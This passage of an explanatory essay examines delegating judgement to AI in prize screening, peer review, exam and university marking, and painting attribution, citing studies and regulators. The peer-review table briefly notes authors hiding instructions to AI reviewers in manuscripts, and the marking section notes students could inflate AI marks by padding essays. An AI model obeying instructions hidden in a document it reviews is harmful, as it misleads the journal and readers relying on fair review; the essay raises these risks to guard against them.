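| Assess | Judge how good each story is | Jurors, who may consult AI after reading |
| Decide | Choose ten winners | Jurors |
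| Give reasons | Explain why each winner won | A juror, with AI tidying the prose |
| Hear appeals | Reconsider a disqualified story | A person who did not disqualify it |

Two people should fill in such a table separately and then compare their answers. If they disagree about who should judge, they have probably understood the claim differently. The answers about standards and errors can change as AI improves, so the organisers should revisit them every year or so.

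### A published map of peer review

Few institutions have published an analysis this detailed, but a paper on peer review comes close. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues from Oxford and several other universities, matches five problems of human reviewing with uses of AI, the obstacles to each use and possible safeguards.

| Problem | Use of AI | Obstacle | Safeguard |
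|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Find reviewers quickly; produce reports in minutes | Reviewers lose skills and accept output uncritically | Use AI to add to human judgement, not replace it |
| Cost and uneven burden | Save reviewers' time; widen the pool | Unpublished work may leak | Use models that do not train on what users enter, or run them locally |
| Inconsistent reviews | Have several AI agents read from different perspectives | False statements; bias from training data | Give models search tools; compare them with real reviewers |
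| Missed errors | Check mathematics, statistics and citations | Authors may hide instructions to the AI in a manuscript | Technical defences, with a human check at the end |
| Bias | Correct models' biases; help authors who are not native English speakers | Models may miss radically new work and make prose more uniform | Train on varied scholarly traditions; treat disagreement as a possible sign of originality |

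Porsdam Mann and colleagues offer these pairings as hypotheses for pilot projects. They rightly compare AI with how human reviewers actually perform. In one experiment, editors sent out a manuscript with eight deliberate weaknesses, and the average reviewer found two. Reviewers of the same manuscript also agree little more than chance would predict, scoring about 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In another test, GPT-4, now a very old model, found the planted errors in seven of thirteen short papers. With planted errors, the right answers are agreed in advance, so a journal could run the same test on a current model before using it.

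The map is less useful for deciding what to delegate because it groups tasks by problem rather than by step. It lists both finding a reviewer and writing the review under "delay". Delegating either task saves time, but an editor can easily replace an unsuitable reviewer, whereas the review is much of the reason to trust a published paper. The paper also lists predicting which submissions will get poor reviews as a way to save time. That prediction belongs to the screening step, and a journal that acted on it could reject a submission before any expert had read it.

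The paper separately grades the risk of involving AI as small when AI checks formatting or references, greater when it drafts a review that a person edits, and greatest when it replaces the reviewer. It says that a reviewer who edits a draft keeps clear authority over the decision, and estimates that editing might take a couple of hours, while writing a review from scratch takes anywhere from a handful of hours to dozens. But some of the hours saved may be those in which the reviewer would have read the submission and formed a view. As with marking, the draft is decision support only if the reviewer has read the submission first. Some venues, including the machine-learning conference ICML, have rules about which parts of a review AI may help with.

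*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) takes the stricter view that today's AI systems should not produce reviews at all. It calls for proper testing before deployment because acceptance at a leading conference can change a researcher's career. Like other objections based on accuracy, this one could no longer apply once a system passed the tests. It also leaves AI plenty of work that isn't reviewing, such as checking reference lists.

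### When screening is the real decision

Suppose AI cuts the 1,000 stories to 100 and the jury picks ten of those. The jury chose every winner, but AI made 900 of the 990 rejections, or 91%. On the ten-level scale, narrowing the options is only level 3. That low rating may be fair when a computer offers a controller three manoeuvres out of six, but a juror can't notice the absence of a story she never knew about.

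Now suppose that AI discarded two stories that the jury would have put among its ten. By the jury's standard, 898 of AI's 900 rejections (99.8%) were right, but two of the ten prizes went to the wrong stories.

The organisers might read 50 of the rejected stories, chosen at random, as a check. The chance that these include neither of the two is

(850/900) × (849/899) ≈ 0.89

so the chance of including at least one is about 11%. Even then, the reader has to recognise it as a likely winner. For an even chance of including one, they would have to read 264 of the rejected stories. For a 95% chance, they would need 699, and by then they might as well read them all. If AI had discarded all ten of the stories that the jury would have chosen, a check of 50 would still include none of them more than half the time.

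Random checks can find common faults, such as rejecting stories written in dialect, if many entrants write that way, but they are bad at finding the few exceptional works that a prize is meant to reward. Reading the stories just below the cut would help if AI had ranked good stories only slightly too low, but a story it had completely misinterpreted might be anywhere in the ranking. A better test would be to have people screen all 1,000 of one year's stories without seeing AI's ranking, then check where AI had placed the winners. Ten winners would give only a rough answer, but it would probably be enough for the organisers to notice a serious problem.

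Human screeners also reject good stories. A prize that used tired volunteers for the first cut might well reject fewer good stories with AI, and its claim about the jury was already rather imprecise. If it switched to AI for that reason, it should tell entrants who or what drew up the shortlist.

The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes the same pattern in business, where a recruiter reviews an AI shortlist or a procurement director sees a ranked list of suppliers. It advises companies to record what the system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, as well as who approved the outcome. For screening, the simplest record counts all the rejections and notes who or what made each one.

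Regulators also look beyond the final approval. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), treats a conclusion that influences later action as a possible decision. The EU's highest court took a similar view of credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling. The guidance excludes simply applying a rule a person has already set. This roughly matches the difference between checking form and screening.

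### Letting AI advance a case but never reject it

Since wrong rejections are so hard to notice, an institution can let AI advance a case or put it in a queue, but allow only a person to turn it down. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes this rule for humanitarian aid. Its system ranks households by need, predicts how aid would affect them and builds a queue for a person to review, but "may not reject anyone on its own".

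He argues that technology should change work slowly where a mistake deprives somebody of aid, though it can do so quickly where a mistake only wastes a trip. He also wants the final decision to stay with a person whom others can ask for reasons. Past errors support his caution. In Togo, a programme that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest people missed 53% of those eligible in its rural evaluation. The government's alternatives, which selected people by area, would have missed between 55% and 67%. These figures show how many people a targeting system can leave out, but not that human judgement would have done better.

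The rule works best when there is room for everyone who qualifies. A benefits office could let AI approve clear renewals at once and send the rest to an official. If AI wrongly approved a claim, the office would lose some money, but no eligible person would lose a benefit because of AI's decision. Some might wait longer, which would matter if AI were less likely to recognise one group's valid claims.

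The official still has to look properly at the cases that AI did not approve. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that a person's part in a decision must be active and not just a token gesture. If the official simply rejects every doubtful case, AI is in effect rejecting people.

The rule also protects applicants better than it protects outsiders. If AI could pass medical students but only examiners could fail them, no student would fail because of a machine. But patients could be treated by doctors whom no examiner had found competent, even though the qualification is supposed to mean that one had. In such cases, wrongly accepting someone can be a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting them.

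A fixed number of places causes a different problem, because advancing one case displaces another. Nowak shows this with his own system, which he ran on 400,000 invented households with a budget of $12 million. The money ran out after the system had proposed aid for 109,650 of the 272,508 households that could not cover their basic needs. The system had rejected nobody, but the other 162,858 households in need were left out of the plan, and an official who reviewed only the proposed grants would never have seen them.

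The plan also included only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest scores for need. The planner favours households where each dollar relieves the most need, so it tends to pass over large families, whose basic needs cost more. One household ranked 281st for need, with almost no income or other aid, got nothing. Another, ranked 221,544th, got a small grant because about $40 was enough to close its gap. The households are synthetic, so these figures do not measure how often this would happen in a real programme, but the mechanism would be the same. Nowak concludes that reviewers must know what the queue's ranking measures, and that a programme might need an explicit rule to protect large families.

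The story prize would have the same problem if AI "advanced" 100 stories to a jury with time for only 100. An institution can test whether the rule protects anyone by checking what happens to a case that AI does not advance. If a person will consider it while places remain, AI has only affected the order; otherwise, AI has rejected it.

An institution with limited places can avoid this by waiting to fill any of them until people have considered every case, but then using AI may save very little work. If nine out of ten benefit renewals are clear approvals, officials need to read only the remaining tenth. But if 990 of 1,000 stories must lose and only a person may reject a story, people still have to read nearly all of them.

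## Awarding marks and degrees

Several people contribute to a single grade, and some of them finish their part before the student sits the exam. In England the main school exams are GCSEs, taken at about 16, and A-levels, taken at about 18. The regulator, Ofqual, makes rules for the awarding organisations that set and mark them. Ofqual (2026) counts 248 awarding organisations, which issued 11.8 million certificates in 2024–25, including vocational ones. Universities award degrees under their own rules, but their marks go through much the same steps.

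### From script to certificate

A mark is worth little unless the student did the work. Ofqual (2024) says it told awarding organisations that a remote exam invigilated only by AI would probably break the rules. Coursework is harder to protect. According to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that he was worried about extended-writing coursework, which accounts for 20% of A-level history and English.

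Examiners write the mark scheme before anyone marks a script. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, describes three kinds of scheme. An objective scheme gives one correct answer. A points-based scheme lists things that earn credit, and the marker looks for them. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of work, and the marker chooses the description that fits best, then a mark within that level.

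If the answer to a question is "oxygen", examiners have to decide in advance whether to accept a misspelling or the chemical symbol. Marking it then takes very little judgement. With a levels-based essay, most of the judgement happens while somebody reads it, so the core judgement can come at different steps for two questions on the same paper. AI already helps some organisations draft questions, but examiners decide what earns credit.

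Markers train on sample scripts until they apply the mark scheme as the principal examiner does. AI can help with this training, and it can mark alongside the examiner as a check. Awarding organisations can't afford to have two people mark every script, so a second examiner usually sees a script only if a quality check selects it or the student queries the result. For assessments that schools and colleges mark themselves, the awarding body City & Guilds lets assessors use AI but holds them fully accountable for the marks and feedback they give (*Using AI with confidence*).

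AI is probably most useful at present in moderation. Bauckham told MPs that it can detect unexpected patterns in an examiner's marking. Someone still has to find out whether the examiner has become too strict or had a batch of weak scripts.

People then set the grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade, with help from statistical models. Ofqual doesn't class these models as AI, a term it reserves for systems that can go beyond their original purpose and make decisions without a person. Statistical models can still cause trouble. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams, Ofqual used an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results to adjust the A-level grades teachers had proposed. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the proposed grades. After protests, the government went back to the teachers' grades within a week. Students who objected to the algorithm's grades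 had no exam script for an examiner to review.

At a university, a board of examiners confirms the marks and decides the class of each degree. Much of this is arithmetic, but the board may also have to decide what to do about a student who was ill. AI could help the board compare marking across courses. Students can then appeal. In school exams, an appeal can lead to a review of the marking, and Ofqual's rules require both the original marker and the reviewer to be people.

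### Ofqual's two reasons

In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to every awarding organisation to say that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work. A slide from Ofqual (2026) for school exams officers applies this to every component of a qualification, including coursework. The rule follows from the definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023) quotes as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and who uses criteria to judge what a student has achieved. AI can't be an assessor because it is not a person.

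Ofqual justifies the rule partly by its regulations, which require human judgement in marking decisions. It also justifies the rule as a precaution, because AI might be biased or inaccurate, and people might be unable to tell how it arrived at a mark.

If a system passed every test that Ofqual could devise, precaution would no longer justify the rule, but the system would still not be a person. To allow it as a sole marker, Ofqual would have to change its definition, which it has the power to do. Ofqual hints that it might, because it says it needs more evidence before it can be sure that AI is suitable as a sole marker. It would have little reason to ask for that evidence if it would only ever accept a person.

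Ofqual's public statements mix the two reasons. Its *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls AI "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking and, in the same passage, cites the requirement for human judgement. Bauckham told MPs that AI was not "yet" ready because it still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge. Dyson's *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (2026) reports that in July Bauckham planned to call for laws stating what AI "absolutely cannot" be allowed to do. An awarding organisation deciding whether to invest in AI marking would want to know whether the obstacle is temporary.

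Ofqual has no such objection to a computer that marks by fixed rules which examiners wrote. In that case, the examiners made the judgement when they wrote the rules. But Williamson points out that telling a language model to apply examiners' mark scheme doesn't build the scheme into the model. An examiner can read a fixed rule and know what mark any answer will get, but can't know what mark a language model will give until it has marked the answer.

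Williamson also argues that no current AI exercises academic judgement, because this means deliberating about another person's thinking, and AI lacks the cognitive abilities to do so. This claim is partly philosophical, and more accurate AI marking wouldn't settle it. Ofqual doesn't need the claim to justify requiring a human marker, since it could require one simply because students have been promised one.

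The word "sole" means the rule clearly forbids an exam with no human marker, but it is much less clear how little a human marker may do. Williamson asks whether it would count as human review if specialists only monitored the statistics of machine-marked questions, but doesn't answer.

Ofqual updated its 2024 paper on 16 July 2026. The new summary is more positive about AI, saying it can improve efficiency and support growth across the sector. But BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf children, repeats Ofqual's statement that its regulatory approach "remains the same". Companies are still preparing for more AI marking. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* says the firm is adding AI marking to its exam platform, alongside human markers, and that some countries want to move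 faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

### Why agreement with examiners is not enough

"AI marking" can refer to very different systems. Williamson describes five:

| System | Where examiners' judgement enters | Can an expert trace how it reached a mark? | Does the same answer always get the same mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | In the rules | Yes | Yes |
| Machine learning that uses chosen features, such as vocabulary | In the choice of features and the human-marked answers it learns from | Yes | Yes |
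| Neural network trained on human-marked answers | In those answers | No | Yes |
| Language model given extra training on human-marked answers | In those answers | No | Not necessarily |
| General language model with instructions | In the mark scheme and instructions | No | Not necessarily |

A general model is attractive for marking school exams because awarding organisations have no marked answers on which to train a specialised one. They write new papers for each session and almost never try out the questions beforehand. This also means they can't test the general model on a new paper until examiners have marked some of the scripts.

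Developers usually test a system by comparing its marks with examiners' marks. But an exam is valid only if its marks support the conclusions people draw from them, and agreement with examiners doesn't establish that. If students who know more history also write longer essays, the marks from a program that only counted words would match examiners' marks fairly often. The program wouldn't assess knowledge of history, though, and it would become useless as soon as students found out how it worked. Williamson notes that if agreement is the only evidence, an awarding organisation can claim that its system predicts examiners' marks, but not that it measures the same thing.

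Two examiners often disagree because each has quirks, so a student's mark may depend partly on who gives it. But a machine can apply the same quirk to every script, perhaps by penalising a kind of spelling mistake that one group of students makes more often. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton, who thinks the public tolerates random error more readily than bias because exams exist to replace nepotism and bribery in handing out opportunities.

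Ofqual also requires markers to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's answer. Nobody could tell from a mark of 14 whether the model had ignored the second half of the essay. An awarding organisation could test this by replacing the second half with nonsense and checking whether the mark fell, but it would have to repeat the test for many kinds of answer.

Much of Williamson's evidence about language models comes from GPT-4 and other systems of that period, which are now very old. In one study she cites, GPT-4o was better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than the essay's score. In another, GPT-4 matched expert markers on short reading-comprehension answers. Neither result is strong evidence of what a current model would do. The argument about agreement still holds because it doesn't depend on the model.

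The e-Assessment Association, which promotes technology in assessment, mostly welcomes Ofqual's July paper in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* and raises only mild objections. It points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard. It thinks AI should be judged on whether it can improve assessment, not on whether it is perfect, and that the need for human oversight is no reason to avoid innovation. It cites a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses and referred uncertain cases to people.

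Whether 91% is good depends on the questions. It would be remarkably high for 30-mark essays, but might be lower than an ordinary examiner would achieve on one-mark questions. Referring only some answers to people also means that students may face slightly different standards, which Williamson lists as a risk to fairness. The association is right that Ofqual should compare AI with real examiners, who also make mistakes. If examiners and AI together make fewer mistakes than examiners alone, keeping AI out would harm students, but Ofqual's rule already allows examiners and AI to be used together.

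### The Cambridge-led test

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led study from May 2026, tested much newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At three universities, 125 students volunteered 761 psychology exam and coursework essays that examiners had marked between 2022 and 2025. The researchers tried a range of instructions, from a single sentence to a full marking rubric with the expected spread of marks. They chose the best instructions for each model on 153 of the essays, then used them on all 761, including those 153, which probably inflated the models' results slightly.

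The combined marks of the three models compared with the official marks as follows:

| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap, out of 100 | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the models matched an essay's class around half the time, which is the unweighted average of the three percentages. Because Manchester Metropolitan supplied most of the essays, the match rate across all essays was lower, at about 44%.

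The researchers suspect that AI did best at Cambridge because the marks there had the narrowest range, but this can't be the whole explanation. A narrow range makes it easier to hit the right class but usually makes it harder to put essays in the right order, and the models did that best at Cambridge too. The type of assessment may also matter, since all the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams and all the Manchester ones were coursework.

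The models tended to give middling marks. Essays that examiners had marked at 75, a clear first, got several points less from every model on average, while essays marked at 50 got several points more. Some of this would happen with a second human marker. Suppose two examiners' marks have the same average of 62 and the same spread, with a correlation of 0.6. Essays that one examiner marks at 75 will get about 70 from the other on average (62 + 0.6 × 13 = 69.8), though neither is biased towards the middle.

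The spread of the marks is therefore better evidence of a real bias. A second examiner would normally use about as much of the scale as the first, but the models used less. On a measure where 1 means the same spread as the human marks, the models scored between 0.47 and 0.82. A narrower spread could deny a student a first or let a failing essay pass.

AI also gave higher marks to essays with more words, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. These features were almost unrelated to the examiners' marks. A student who learned this could gain marks from AI by padding their essays.

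The study's results largely resolve the worry about consistency in Ofqual's working paper. When the models re-marked 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed with one another more closely than with the examiners. This agreement shouldn't reassure a university, because the models shared a bias towards the middle of the mark range, and combining their marks didn't remove it.

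OpRaise concludes that none of the systems is good enough yet. But at Cambridge the models agreed with examiners about as well as examiners usually agree with one another, so "good enough" may be a lower standard than it sounds. The type of work seems to matter a great deal. On AlGhamdi's computer graphics paper that same spring, Claude came far closer to the lecturer's marks than any model did on these essays. Newer models have since come out, so a university would do better to repeat the test on its own scripts than to rely on either result. OpRaise recommends local testing in any case.

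### What students have been promised

Students in OpRaise's focus groups said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. But when the researchers kept AI's feedback as short as the examiners', staff and students found it hard to tell which was which. These findings are compatible, because a student may want to know that a lecturer has read her essay even if she couldn't tell from the comments whether one had.

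Williamson describes high-stakes exams as part of a social contract. Students spend years preparing and take a standard test, and in return employers and universities accept the results. Students at 16 and 18 currently expect an expert to judge their work, and she argues that any use of AI has to account for that expectation. A system that specialists consider accurate could still damage confidence in the grades if students couldn't understand or challenge what it did.

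Expectations can change, so they don't justify keeping human markers for ever. But students have little choice about sitting GCSEs, and those halfway through a course can't switch to an exam with a different kind of marker. If Ofqual ever allowed AI to mark alone, it would be fairer to announce the change before the affected students began their courses.

The change might also be hard to reverse. Many examiners are teachers who mark in the summer and take what they learn back to their classrooms, and Williamson warns that schools could lose this knowledge. OpRaise similarly warns that universities might struggle to return to human marking once they had moved the staff and money elsewhere. Marking standards could also become outdated, because a system trained on this year's marks would keep applying this year's idea of a good answer after teachers had changed theirs.

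### Tests that machines already score

Outside England's school system, machines have scored important tests for years. Automated essay scoring is well established in the GRE, which many American graduate schools use in admissions, and in TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Williamson describes lighter oversight for the Duolingo English Test, where specialists monitor the statistics of machine-scored questions. In 2024, Texas moved most scoring of written answers in its state school tests to computers, and its education agency planned for people to rescore about a quarter of those answers.

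Many institutions accept scores from these tests, and candidates keep taking the tests. This makes it hard to argue that a high-stakes mark must always come from a person.

Automated scoring of language tests is a weaker precedent for marking an A-level history essay. Automated essay scoring has mostly assessed how well pieces of about 300 words are written, not whether their content is right. Language tests also set similar tasks for similar candidates every year, so it is worth paying for thorough evidence that the scoring works. A history examiner has to judge whether an unexpected argument is good, and the questions change each summer.

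Short answers in a science exam are closer to the machine-scored tests, so the case for letting AI mark them is stronger. Ofqual applies the same rule to AI marking of chemistry answers and essays. This is simple to enforce, but it means examiners must keep marking some questions where the mark scheme already contains the important judgements.

### Academic judgement in university law

Ofqual's rule doesn't apply to degrees, but universities in England and Wales have another legal reason to care who decided a mark. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA, the student ombudsman, from reviewing academic judgement. Courts have been just as reluctant to review it, and Wonkhe quotes the view that it would be "jejune and inappropriate" for a judge to say what class of degree a student deserved. A university can therefore dismiss a complaint from a student who simply thinks an essay was worth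 more.

Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe that a university could forfeit this protection if a model chose the mark and no expert formed a view. The OIA already says that a decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. Its draft new scheme goes further and describes such a decision as one that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make.

The argument probably establishes less than the article's title, "AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card", suggests. The mark an essay deserves is still for an expert to decide, even if a machine marked it first. The OIA would presumably still refuse to say that a 58 should have been a 62. But it could find that the university had never had an expert judge the essay, and recommend that an academic mark it, with no guarantee of a higher mark. Re-marking one essay would be a small inconvenience, but if a department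 had used AI to mark a whole year's work, every student in that year could ask for the same.

The MBA student's complaint about allegedly AI-written feedback didn't test this, because the university denied that AI had written it and the OIA accepted the marker's account. A university that officially used AI in marking could not rely on such a denial, so its marker would have to explain what they had read and how they had reached their own view.

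A marker who had read every essay could do that easily, but would have saved little time. Dickinson suspects that a first pass by AI saves time only when the academic doesn't redo the thinking, in which case the mark is no longer the academic's judgement.

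## Attributing authorship of paintings and texts

An attribution is an authoritative statement of who made a work. Unlike a mark, which doesn't exist until an examiner decides on it, the authorship of a painting is a fact that predates any scholar's judgement. An attribution can therefore be simply wrong, and AI could be right about a painting when every expert is mistaken. With old paintings, though, there is usually no way to check, because the artist and all the witnesses are dead, so scholars have to argue from what survives.

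### How scholars attribute a painting

Experts use three kinds of evidence to attribute a work. Connoisseurship means looking closely at the work and comparing it with others whose authorship is more secure. Provenance is the record of where the work has been, including sales, inventories and letters. Technical analysis examines the materials and the layers beneath the surface.

Otis (2026) describes technical work on *Vision of Zacharias in the Temple*, a panel dated 1633. X-ray scanning found pigments and layers of brushwork like those in accepted Rembrandts, and the panel's tree rings showed that the tree was felled between 1625 and 1640. These findings make a much later forgery unlikely, but they can't easily rule out a pupil who worked beside Rembrandt.

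In CODART's *On AI and Connoisseurship* (2023), the Rubens scholar Nils Büttner explains why it is so difficult to tell a master's paintings from his workshop's. Rubens and his assistants used panels bought by the dozen and dipped their brushes into the same pots of paint. Rubens charged twice as much for his own pictures as for the workshop's, and today the difference can be a thousandfold or more. Technical analysis therefore helps least with some of the attributions that affect price most, and these depend heavily on a connoisseur's eye.

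Connoisseurs get their standing from years of study and from colleagues who accept their conclusions, not from a license. The most influential are usually museum curators, expert committees and whoever compiles the artist's catalogue raisonné, the standard list of accepted works. They often disagree. Smithsonian magazine describes a canvas that the Art Institute of Chicago exhibited in 2026 as a workshop copy of a Rembrandt panel. One scholar argues that Rembrandt painted the canvas, while the museum's experts think someone else did.

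Attributions also change over time. A century ago, one estimate put the number of Rembrandt's works at 711. By 1989 a committee of Dutch art historians had cut the number to about 250, and it later restored about 90. Holland reports in *Masterpiece or cheap copy?* that the Warhol and Haring foundations no longer authenticate works, and that experts fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

Some art historians are trying to make human attributions easier to check. In *The attribution of two portraits of Rembrandt revisited*, Rulkens, Peels and colleagues (2025) repeated a 1998–99 study of two similar portraits in The Hague and Nuremberg. The dissertation *Rembrandt and Rubens Revisited* (2026) suggests using structured methods to find where experts agree. A connoisseur's reasoning can be as opaque as any machine's, but a scholar who publishes an attribution can at least be questioned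 about it.

### What an image classifier does

Many of the AI verdicts in the news come from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Schaerf, Popovici and Postma (2023), in *Art Authentication with Vision Transformers*, tested several on van Gogh. Carina Popovici runs Art Recognition, a Swiss company that sells such analyses and produced most of the disputed results below. The method works like this:

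1. The researchers collected photographs of 654 accepted van Goghs. They also assembled a "contrast set" of works by other people, with 69 imitations and 600 paintings by artists with related styles, such as Cézanne.
2. They cut each photograph into patches. A large photograph gave 16 small patches, which show brushwork, and one large square from the middle, which shows more of the composition.
3. They took neural networks that had already learned to recognise things in ordinary photographs and trained them to tell the two sets apart. They kept some paintings back for testing.
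4. For each patch of a test painting, the network produced a number between 0 (not van Gogh) and 1 (van Gogh).
5. The average of these numbers was the painting's score. Above 0.5, the painting counted as a van Gogh.

The best network classified 92.5% of the test paintings correctly, mainly by distinguishing van Gogh's work from that of Cézanne and the other related artists. It classified nearly half of the imitations as genuine, but this hardly affected the overall score because there were so few of them.

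Schaerf and her colleagues then removed the related artists and used a contrast set of 137 imitations. The share of imitations that one network recognised rose from 53% to 84%, while its accuracy on real van Goghs fell from 91% to 88%. Some of the improvement may have come from an easier test, because the new imitations were in the test set as well as the training set.

In *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries*, Ostmeyer, Schaerf and colleagues (2023) added AI-generated fakes to their networks' training set. The networks then detected almost 80% of human-made forgeries. However, the researchers had only 19 such forgeries, so each test contained about three.

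A more recent system attempts the harder task of distinguishing a master's work from that of the people around him. Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues (2026), in *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine*, report 95.8% accuracy when their system was highly confident. According to Múlt-kor's *Mesterséges intelligencia segíthet megkülönböztetni Rembrandt műveit tanítványai festményeitől* (2026), its overall accuracy was 91.5%, and the collection of 1,325 paintings included 311 Rembrandts and 158 works by his pupils. A program that always answered "not Rembrandt" would be right 77% of the time on that collection. Colizzi and Soares da Costa (2026) reached only about 72% with another Rembrandt classifier, but the two systems' results are comparable only if the paintings were equally hard to tell apart.

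The newer system also shows which parts of a picture affected its score. menow.fr's *Retrouvé dans un grenier, ce portrait vendu 1,41 million de dollars intrigue* describes how the system was used on a portrait found in an attic in Maine and gave it a score of 84.7% for Rembrandt. If the system flags the hands in a portrait, a researcher can exclude them and see how the score changes. A specialist can then investigate whether a pupil painted the hands or a restorer altered them.

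### Why "91% negative" is not a 91% chance

In 2026 Art Recognition reported a result of 91% negative for a painting of Saint Francis in Philadelphia, which scholars attribute to Jan van Eyck. The number describes how strongly a network associates a photograph with one of two groups of examples, not the probability that van Eyck didn't paint the work. Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can’t tell you* points out that different examples, or photographs taken in different conditions, could produce a different number.

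A score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 91% of the paintings that score 91% negative are by someone else. Neural networks often give higher scores than their accuracy justifies. Even a well-calibrated score may mislead when the paintings in question differ from those in the test.

The error rates of the van Gogh classifier show why. Suppose a museum system attributes 1,000 paintings to van Gogh, and 950 of them are genuine. A classifier that wrongly rejects 12.5% of genuine works will reject about 119 of the 950. If it catches 84% of imitations, it will also reject 42 of the other 50. Only 26% of its 161 rejections will be correct. If half of the 1,000 paintings were imitations, 87% of its rejections would be correct.

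This example counts every rejection equally, though a more extreme score would normally be stronger evidence. Either way, how much to trust a negative result depends on how strong the earlier reasons were for accepting the painting. An image classifier doesn't have that information, because its only input is the picture.

The training set also depends on earlier human attributions. In the early twentieth century the dealer Otto Wacker sold more than 30 fake van Goghs, and Ostmeyer and colleagues note that many of them entered Jacob de la Faille's catalogue raisonné. Schaerf and colleagues used this catalogue to choose their genuine van Goghs, but left out works that present-day experts doubt. Otherwise, they would have trained their networks to treat the Wacker fakes in it as genuine.

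The contrast set needs the same care. Theirs included two pictures that auction houses had described as "attributed to" van Gogh, which normally means the auctioneer thinks he probably painted them.

Comparing parts of the same painting reduces reliance on earlier attributions. Case Western Reserve University describes a study that mapped the tiny ridges left by brushes on two El Greco paintings and used AI to look for patterns across the surface. This might show whether several people worked on a painting, but it wouldn't by itself identify them. An outside expert told Scientific American that the sample was too small to settle who painted what.

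### The disputed verdicts

Holland and Artnet News' *Van Eyck Attribution Dispute Pits Art Historians Against A.I. Firm* report these results from Art Recognition:

| Painting | Scholars' view | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| *Saint Francis*, Philadelphia | Van Eyck | 91% not van Eyck |
| *Saint Francis*, Turin | Van Eyck | 86% not van Eyck |
| *The Lute Player*, Badminton House | Copy after Caravaggio | Almost 86% Caravaggio |
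| *The Lute Player*, Wildenstein Collection | Caravaggio | Probably a copy, with less certainty |
| *Samson and Delilah*, London | Rubens | 91% not Rubens |
| De Brécy Tondo | Disputed | 85% not Raphael |
| Van Gogh portrait, Oslo | Long disputed | 97% van Gogh |

For *The Lute Player*, the AI reached the opposite conclusion from scholars on two of the three versions. Scholars also accept the third, in the Hermitage, as a Caravaggio. But the Oslo result matched the museum's later research, which used technical analysis and van Gogh's letters.

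The van Eyck results look particularly weak. *AI challenges attribution of two Van Eyck panels* explains that the system was meant to recognise his hand from its brushstrokes. Maximiliaan Martens, a van Eyck specialist at Ghent University, told Artnet News that the brushstrokes are barely visible even under a microscope. Only about twenty of his paintings survive, so there is very little to train on. The museum study *Jan van Eyck* also notes that the Turin version is four times as large as the Philadelphia version, which is on parchment. A network could be reacting to a picture's size or surface rather than to who painted it. None of this proves that van Eyck painted either version, and scholars have long struggled to explain why there are two.

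Büttner objected to the *Samson and Delilah* result for similar reasons. The company said that about 200 images were normally enough to train a model, but Rubens produced some 1,800 painted compositions and 800 oil sketches. These range from 20 centimetres to several metres across, so a photograph that captures every brushstroke of a sketch may show almost none in an altarpiece. Büttner concluded that such results could not justify changing an attribution.

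Büttner later worked with Art Recognition on a portrait attributed to van Dyck. According to the company's *Anthony van Dyck’s Portrait of Don Felipe de Guzmán*, he and the AI independently rejected the attribution, the AI with a score of 79%. Their agreement is some evidence that the method works, but it is weaker evidence because Büttner had also approved the van Dycks in the training set, so the AI's result depended partly on his judgment of what a van Dyck looks like.

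Two AI systems produced conflicting results about who painted the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Madonna and Child. In 2023, researchers at the University of Bradford used facial recognition to compare its Madonna with the one in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna* and concluded that the same artist had "undoubtedly" painted both. Art Recognition's model then gave an 85% probability that Raphael had not painted the tondo.

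Art Recognition's *Raphael* argues that facial recognition exists to match faces and was never suitable for authenticating paintings. This is convincing, because a good copy of a Raphael face should also match. The Bradford group later built a system more like Art Recognition's, but trained it on 49 Raphaels and no imitation Madonnas, while Art Recognition used more than 100 Raphaels and included fake Madonnas in its contrast set. The company is describing a rival, though it published its own Raphael dataset so that others could check its work. In giving this explanation, it also concedes that the choice of training pictures can change the verdict.

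Art Recognition sometimes scores parts of a picture separately. Its *Raphael’s Collaborative Practice* gives the faces of the Virgin and Child in the Flaget Madonna a 97% score for Raphael and attributes the rest to someone else. That fits what historians know of Raphael's workshop, but it would also fit a copyist who took the most care over the faces.

In late 2024 a Swiss auction house used the company's research to support the sale of three works. One, a watercolour, sold under the name of Marianne von Werefkin for 15,000 Swiss francs. According to Popovici, there was little other evidence that von Werefkin had painted it. Of these cases, this one comes closest to delegating an attribution. There will probably be more like it, because few owners would pay for months of scholarly research on a watercolour at that price.

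### What Beltracchi's forgeries prove

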